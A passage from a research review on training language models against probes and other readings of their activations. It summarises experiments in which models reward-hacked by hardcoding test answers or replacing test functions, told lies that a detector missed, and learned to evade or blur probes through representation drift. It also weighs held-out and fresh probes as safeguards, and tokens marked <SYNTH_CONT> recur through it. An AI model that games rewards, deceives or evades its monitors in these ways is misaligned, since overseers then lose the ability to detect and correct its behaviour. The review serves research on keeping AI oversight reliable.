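On one view, the harm depends on how shallow a feature the reading detects. If a probe responds mostly to words typical of cheating, a model can avoid detection by using different words. If the probe responds to something the model needs to cheat, such as a representation of which inputs the tests check, hiding it should be harder. When many later computations use the same direction, as with the concepts that the Jacobian lens finds, all of those computations would have to change together.

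This makes evasion harder to learn, but not impossible. The rotated network represents cheating as fully as the original did, but the old probe misses it.

Whether training spoils a reading also depends on how well the model can do without evading it. Nanda notes that gradient descent usually takes the path of least resistance. If evading the reading is the only way to do well on a task, the reading must be very hard to evade to stay reliable. If an honest solution would do nearly as well, evasion only has to be less attractive than honesty. Suppose cheating scores 1 point and honest work scores 0.95. Cheating with a disguise that loses more than 0.05 points is worse than honesty, provided that training finds the honest solution. If honest work scores only 0.3, disguised cheating still does better as long as the disguise loses less than 0.7 points.

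#### Goodfire and its critics

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use readings to choose what a model learns from each example. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical text in which someone solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on such texts teaches a model both the maths and the pirate talk. A sparse autoencoder can split the training gradient into parts with labels such as "maths" and "pirate talk", and developers would then keep only the maths part.

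Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because training on the text still rewards pirate talk, so the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire therefore follows a principle it calls "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, which computes the gradients). Goodfire says the model has not yet learned a way around some of its other methods of changing the gradient. For reinforcement learning, it runs its reward probe on a frozen copy of the model.

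In the forum thread *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, one critic argues that choosing among labelled parts would help only if developers knew all the parts and interpreted them correctly. Otherwise, selection pressure would shift to the parts that nobody understands. Another critic compares the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine.

The first objection holds for the pirate example because every text there rewards the unwanted trait, but it is too strong as a general rule. If a model can fit the data equally well without the trait, the loss does not reward rebuilding it somewhere else, and incomplete labels may be good enough. Developers would need to know which situation they are in, and they cannot work that out from the labels alone.

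### When a held-out reading is independent enough

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed a rule that developers should keep a measure they never train on, and should not train on anything remotely similar to it either. A *held-out reading* is one that developers keep back in this way to check the model afterwards. Many people on both sides could accept some version of this rule, but it is difficult to decide what counts as similar.

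Goodfire suggests using tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training, because they have to run all the time. A final test happens only once, so it can use slower tools, such as Activation Oracles or AI agents that investigate the model. But Goodfire admits that the tools may share assumptions, such as superposition, which limits how independent they can be. If a model came to encode something in a way that broke a shared assumption, both sets of tools could miss it.

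In the earlier example, the first detector misses 190 of the 200 bad cases after training. Suppose developers kept back a second detector that originally had the same error rates. If training has not affected it, it misses 20 bad cases, and a case it doesn't flag has only a 2.6% chance of being bad. If the new encoding makes it miss 110, that chance rises to 13%. Two tools can look very different, or make different mistakes before training, and still fail together afterwards. A held-out reading is independent enough if it still catches bad cases in the *trained* model.

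To measure this, researchers need cases of misbehaviour they already know about. They could plant some misbehaviour in a model, train against one reading, and check how much worse other readings become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains. The results would apply to real misbehaviour only if it resembles what they planted.

#### Fresh probes

A probe trained on new labels after the main training may be independent enough to serve as evidence, even if it is the same kind of probe as the one used in training. In the rotation example, the new probe worked perfectly. Developers may need a fresh probe even if training never penalized the old one's readings, because ordinary training can change how a model encodes things (*representation drift*) and make the old probe inaccurate.

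Nanda worries more about retraining the probe as the model trains, for instance every 100 steps, and penalising its score each time. A commenter objects that if the model has so far moved information from one direction to another, it will probably keep doing so, and a new probe can find the information again. Nanda replies that this kind of training pushes the model away from being readable by any probe.

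In the two-number activation, a penalty on the first number can move information about cheating into the second, and retraining the probe then moves the penalty to the second. Eventually no straight line through the plane separates cheating from honesty. The model must then either drop the information or encode it in some other way, for example with vectors that point in every direction but are long for cheating and short for honesty. Retraining therefore makes the penalty harder to evade, as Nanda expects, but if the model does evade it, a final linear probe will not detect the cheating.

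#### Using the result without training on it

The survey *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests training on many detectors with different blind spots, perhaps even all of them. Honest behaviour might then be easier to learn than behaviour that escapes every detector. This is plausible if the detectors fail in different cases, but a developer who trained on all of them would have none left to check whether the training had worked. The survey also says that holding some back may be very important.

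If a held-out reading flags a problem, penalising the model for it turns the reading into a training signal. The survey lists other options, such as repairing the test that let a model cheat. Discarding the flagged responses and training on the rest still favours responses that the reading misses. Starting again with a different method, as MacDermott proposes, preserves more of the reading's value as evidence, as long as the developers do not choose the new method because it stops the reading from flagging problems. If they keep adjusting their methods until the flags stop, they are optimising against the reading themselves, even if no gradient passes through it.

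## What happened when models were trained on readings of their activations

Researchers have trained models on probe scores in several ways. Each method can be judged by whether the unwanted behaviour became rarer and whether probes could still detect the remaining cases. One can happen without the other. Some models trained against a detector kept the behaviour while the detector's score fell. Others improved, and new probes or probes not used in training still worked on them.

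### Choosing training examples with a probe

A developer can use a probe only to choose the texts a model trains on. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried this with the base version of Gemma 3 1B, which had no training in politeness. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments, and a linear probe at layer 20 scored the replies for toxicity. For each comment, the reply with the lowest score became the preferred half of a training pair, and the reply with the highest score became the rejected half. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). In a comparison run, a text classifier chose the pairs instead.

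Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. The table gives the results after training. *AUC* is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wehner and Fritz fitted the held-out probes to the original model and the new probes to the trained one.

| What chose the pairs | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
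|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, probes did worst on the model trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores rewards a model for keeping whatever the probe detects, since the model has to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. But the DPO loss contains only the two texts. The probe scored the replies before training began, so neither its score nor the classifier's was in the loss.

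Another possible reason is that the classifier was also used to label replies as toxic in the final test. Training on pairs chosen with it may have removed the obvious cases and left borderline ones, which are harder for any probe to detect. Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Each condition had a single run, and the toxicity rate came from 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies. The result shows that a probe can still work after being used to choose training pairs, but it is weak evidence that this use protects the probe.

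That experiment never rewarded a toxic reply for escaping the probe. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built that incentive in. They simulated labellers who like a lie unless a detector alerts them to it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. The chance of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ was

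$$\frac{e^{R_a}}{e^{R_a}+e^{R_b}}$$

so an undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time. A detected one should have won 12% of the time by this formula, although the paper gives 5%.

Cundy and Gleave's detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted to 5% of a 65,000-example dataset. They used it only to label the rest. They trained some models with DPO on the labelled pairs, and others with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes new responses and a reward model scores them.

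The models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their responses at realistic detection rates. With GRPO, how often models lied depended strongly on the share of lies the detector caught. The trained model lied 8% of the time when the detector caught 95% of lies, but models lied in over 85% of responses when it caught fewer than about 70%.

The average detection rate cannot explain this. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a typical lie earns

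$$2(1-t)-t = 2-3t$$

points, which is less than the truth earns whenever $t$ is above one third. At 70% a typical lie earns −0.1. The models must therefore have learned to tell lies that were caught less often than average. GRPO gives a model many chances to come across such lies, because it tries several responses to every question. DPO has one fixed pair to learn from.

The KL penalty also made a large difference. Suppose that before reinforcement learning the model tells an undetected lie in one response out of 1,000 and otherwise tells the truth. With $\beta=0.1$, the extra point multiplies the odds of lying by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000, and the best policy lies 96% of the time. With $\beta=0.2$, the factor is 148 and the best policy lies 13% of the time. Cundy and Gleave also found that, with a detector that caught about 70% of lies, undetected lies made up around 90% of responses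 when $\beta$ was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose.

The detector scored the original model's activations, so a change in the trained model's internal code could not have lowered the scores. It missed lies because the text had changed. In one model that lied 93% of the time, many lies scored below the detector's threshold but still well above honest responses, so a lower threshold would have caught them, with more false alarms.

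Llama 3.1 8B had already been trained to be honest, which probably made honest outcomes easier to reach. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models could accept such a strong KL penalty.

### Gradients through the probe

In their other experiment, Wehner and Fritz put a probe's score directly into the loss. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on toxic comments and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

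with $\lambda=1$ and the probe's own weights fixed. This might help a developer who wants a model to learn facts from an unfiltered website without copying its tone. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the penalty it reached 35%, whether they used one probe or cycled through ten.

The probes remained accurate. With one probe in the loss, that probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. Held-out probes scored 0.947 instead of 0.957, and new probes scored 0.973 instead of 0.958. Neel Nanda asked in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* whether a new probe would still work after training against a fixed one, and here it did. But the penalty also barely changed the behaviour. When Wehner and Fritz ran the ten-probe version in a separate comparison, the same setting gave 37%, so the three-point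 improvement is about as large as the noise.

A high AUC can also hide a problem for anyone who uses the old probe. Suppose that before training, every toxic reply scores 0.9 and every harmless one 0.2. After training, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1. The AUC is 1 both times, because toxic replies still score higher than harmless ones. But a threshold of 0.5 would catch every toxic reply before training and none after. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened, and that choosing a new threshold would restore most of the accuracy. Training on the score meant it could no longer be read as a probability, but the probe's direction still separated toxic text from harmless text.

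*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a harder test, in which probes supplied the only signal for better behaviour. The models included a Llama 3 8B from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a Mistral 7B that had never learned to refuse. At each step the model wrote responses, and a probe gave every token a score $z$, positive for harmful. The loss for each token was

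$$\max(0,\,1+z)$$

which is zero once the score is −1 or lower. A KL term on harmless text protected the model's other abilities.

Models trained with a fixed probe still gave quite harmful responses. In other runs, the researchers refitted the probe for a few steps after every change to the model, and harmful responses became much rarer while general ability stayed about the same. Linear probes and more complex ones gave similar results. Training with a refitted probe also made Qwen3-14B more honest. When asked for an article proving that *T. rex* never existed, the original model wrote one, while the trained model objected that the animal was real.

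The trained models rarely refused harmful requests and more often misread them. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This suggests that training had moved the activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, and that later layers then processed the request as if it were harmless. The response is safe, but few developers would want a model to avoid harm by misreading the request.

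Nanda had worried that repeated refitting would produce a model that no probe could read. In this study, a linear probe trained from scratch on the final model did about as well as one trained on the original. The researchers refitted the probe to a fixed set of labelled completions but applied the penalty to the model's own responses. The new probe may have worked because nothing in the loss rewarded the model for making the harmful and harmless completions in the fixed set hard to tell apart. If so, a probe's success on such prewritten texts would not show whether it can also detect harm in what the trained model writes.

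### Probe scores as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a probe's score can be part of the reward without gradients passing through the probe. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked the claims in Gemma's long answers, and probes learned to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplied that score by ratings of how legible and relevant the response was.

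Probe rewards are attractive because they are cheaper than Gemini's verdicts. Over 300 training steps, the probe rewards cost about $3,800 in computing, and the researchers estimated that Gemini's verdicts would have cost $344,000.

Their main result, a 58% reduction in false claims, is for a whole system that monitors the model and picks the best of 32 proposed corrections. Ten of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which led to fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before training (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not just become vague.

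During training, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model. Prasad and colleagues later tested whether the same probes worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to select the best of 32 corrections, and the success rate was essentially the same with either model's activations. In this run, then, training had not changed the model's internal representations enough to change the probes' selections.

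This test cannot show whether the model had learned to write text that scored well on the probes, because both versions read the same text. Gemini's separate verdicts address that, and they improved during training. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so any consistent mistake it made would appear in both the labels and the verdicts.

The probes that flagged suspicious claims were never part of the reward. On the trained model, 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 61% of all false claims. The main flagging probe had earlier reached an AUC of 0.94, but in an easier setting, so these figures don't show whether training made it worse. A monitor can thus help reduce errors while still missing many of them.

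#### Rewards that also pay for cheating

A language model can easily say "I'm not sure", so it always had an honest way to earn Prasad's reward. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) chose a task where dishonesty earned more reward than honesty. A model had to write a Python function and could see the test that would score it. Because of a penalty on length, the model could earn the most reward by *hardcoding* the expected answer, or writing it directly into the program. A probe for deception then reduced the reward for responses it flagged.

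Training produced honest models when both the probe penalty and the KL penalty were high enough. These models passed the full set of tests as often as models trained without any incentive to cheat, and this held for all four models studied. Retraining the probes during training made little difference to honesty. It had been decisive in the harmfulness study, but there the gradient passed through the probe, which put a fixed probe under much more optimization pressure.

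Results were less consistent on another coding task, where Qwen3-4B could earn full reward by replacing the function that tested its code. In early experiments with three runs per setting, the model learned this trick in every run without the probe penalty and then used it on 79% of test problems. Adding a penalty based on a probe reduced that rate to zero in all three runs, although the probe, which was trained on examples of this trick, was right only about 80% of the time.

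*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extended the work to ten runs per setting. With probes trained on data from outside this task, most runs still ended in cheating, so the three earlier successful runs had made the method look more general than it was. Probes trained on examples of cheating from the task itself again suppressed the cheating.

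Accuracy before training was a poor guide to success. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. Even at 70% or 90% accuracy, these did at least as well as real detectors that were equally accurate or better. With the 90% version the arithmetic is simple. Working code earns 3 points and any code that runs earns 0.5, while the penalty is 3. Cheating therefore earns

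$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 3.5=0.8$$

points on average, and an honest attempt earned about 1.25. A random error cannot be learned, so cheating keeps its low average. A real detector makes mistakes that follow a pattern, and the average reward for cheating can rise if training finds it.

### Drift when nobody trains on the probe

A probe can become unreliable even when nobody uses it in training. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained models on the Python task with ordinary reinforcement learning and no probe penalty. Before this training, general deception probes, which were trained on text from other domains, separated hardcoded solutions from honest ones with an AUC of about 0.99. Afterwards, their AUC was between 0.38 and 0.66. At 0.38, a probe comparing a hardcoded solution with an honest one rates the honest one as more deceptive 62% of the time.

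The activations still contained the information about hardcoding. A new probe, trained on labelled examples from the task itself, reached an AUC of 1.00. This is an example of representation drift.

The model seems to have stopped treating hardcoding as a kind of deception, rather than still representing it as deceptive but in a new direction. If only the direction had changed, a general deception probe fitted to the trained model should have found the new one and worked again, but the probes that failed included general ones trained after reinforcement learning. The model's answers changed in the same way. It endorsed hardcoding as acceptable in between 10% and 40% of its responses before training, and in between 45% and 65% afterwards.

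On this interpretation, the drift changed both what the model represented and how. Before training, the model represented hardcoded solutions along the same direction as other kinds of deception, perhaps because people write about cheating as dishonest. That link helped it predict text. The new training rewarded the model for passing a test, and nothing in the reward required it to keep the link. Reinforcement learning does not, however, change which word a token spells.

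Training doesn't necessarily change a code that no loss holds fixed, however. Later layers depend on the existing code, which probably keeps much of it stable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from base models to models fine-tuned from them, and the probes still worked on models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the available ones had hardly changed. For the same prompt, their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's.

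Stability can also vary between positions within one model. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether probes for a text's authorship transfer between base models and their final versions. At the positions of the text itself, the probes lost on average at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation between the classes at any depth. At the position where the model forms its answer, they transferred only partly, and on one dataset they hardly worked for Gemma 3 4B. This makes sense if further training mostly changes what a model does with its information. A monitor that reads the position just before an answer would then need checking more often than one that reads the user's text.

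Researchers disagree about whether a probe penalty adds to the drift. Taufeeque and colleagues found no more drift with the penalty than without it. But when Wong and colleagues ran the same text through the original and trained models, the trained model's activations got lower probe scores. This happened even in new runs with the task's own probe, so that probe had become less reliable even though cheating stayed rare. The team saw no such drift when they dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, although models in some runs still learned to cheat.

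### Training what a model would say if interrupted

Developers can also change a model's internal concepts without training on readings of its activations. Gurnee and colleagues do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a method they call *counterfactual reflection training*. They argue that if a model reasons with representations of words it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it thinks in that situation, even when nobody asks about it.

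Researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 about 10,000 tasks, stopped it at a random turn in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and asked for a reflection that applied them to the task. For training, they removed the principles and applied the loss only to the words of the reflection. The model learned to give such answers without being shown the principles, but it was not trained on how to continue the task.

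The researchers never asked for a reflection in either test. In one, an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one, and the model had to report on progress. In the other, the model played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another model graded the responses from 0 for openly honest to 1 for fully deceptive. To test whether the new concepts mattered, they also removed the Jacobian lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active during training.

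| | Invented bug: original model | Invented bug: after training | Hidden aim: original model | Hidden aim: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Dishonesty with ethics directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher in the lens before the model had written anything. On the invented bug, removing the directions for these words cancelled nearly all the improvement and left the original model unchanged, which is good evidence that the new concepts caused the improvement. The hidden-aim result is weaker evidence, because removal raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the original model's by 0.10. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement there must have another cause. Fine-tuning on thousands of ethical reflections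 may, for example, make a model more honest in general. Attaching the same reflections to unrelated tasks would test this.

It is less clear whether lens readings remain useful as evidence after this training. No lens score appears in the loss, so training doesn't reward the model for hiding concepts from the lens. But the Jacobian lens shows what a model is disposed to say, and this training teaches it to say "honest" in exactly these situations. Finding "honest" in the lens afterwards mainly confirms that the model learned what it was trained to say. A model that had learned to talk well about honesty when interrupted, and to deceive people otherwise, could give the same reading. The behaviour tests rule out that possibility in this experiment, which the lens alone could not have done.

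Words that suggest deception may remain better evidence, since the method doesn't penalise them. Researchers could check this directly by looking at cases where the trained model still deceives. The lens is still as useful for warning of deception if words such as "trick" appear as often as they did in similar cases before training, but less useful if ethical words appear instead.

### What differed between good and bad outcomes

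The experiments differ in model, task and method all at once, so a comparison between them can only suggest causes.

| Training | Behaviour | Reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Probes choose pairs, toxicity | 14–15% toxic, was 23% | New probes' AUC 0.93–0.99 |
| GRPO, detector catches 95% of lies | 8% lies | Scores similar to honest text |
| GRPO, detector catches 57% of lies | 93% lies | Mostly missed at the old threshold |
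| Gradients through a fixed harm probe | Still quite harmful | Old score misleading |
| Gradients through a refitted harm probe | Much less harmful | New probe about as good as before |
| Reward from a frozen copy, false claims | 10% fewer from the model alone | Reward probes' choices unchanged |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, Python task | Learned to hardcode | General probes 0.38–0.66, fresh probe 1.00 |
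| Reflection training | Dishonesty 0.07, was 0.25 | Lens changed as trained |

The best evidence is for factors that researchers varied within a single setup. More accurate lie detectors and stronger KL penalties both led to honesty in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same for stronger KL and probe penalties. But Wong and colleagues found that heavier penalties, though better at suppressing cheating, were accompanied by more drift. Under the heaviest penalties, some models stopped solving the problems.

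Models also need an honest way to earn the reward. When Wong and colleagues replaced some of the hard programming problems with easier ones, which gave the models more chances to earn the reward properly, only 60% of runs without a detector learned to cheat, compared with all of them before. Having an honest option probably also helps explain the good result on false claims, where a model could always retract a statement it doubted.

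Not backpropagating through the probe seems to help, but it wasn't enough. Cundy and Gleave's worst models were trained without gradients through the detector, which read the original model's activations.

Fresh probes have the best record of any reading in these studies. They worked after preference training, after training with gradients through old probes, and after the drift on the Python task. But each one needed labelled examples of the behaviour it detected. Researchers could label hardcoded programs by inspecting them, and toxic replies with a classifier. Nobody has such labels for a hidden intention, so an auditor would have to rely on a general deception probe trained on other cases, which is the kind that stopped working on the Python task.
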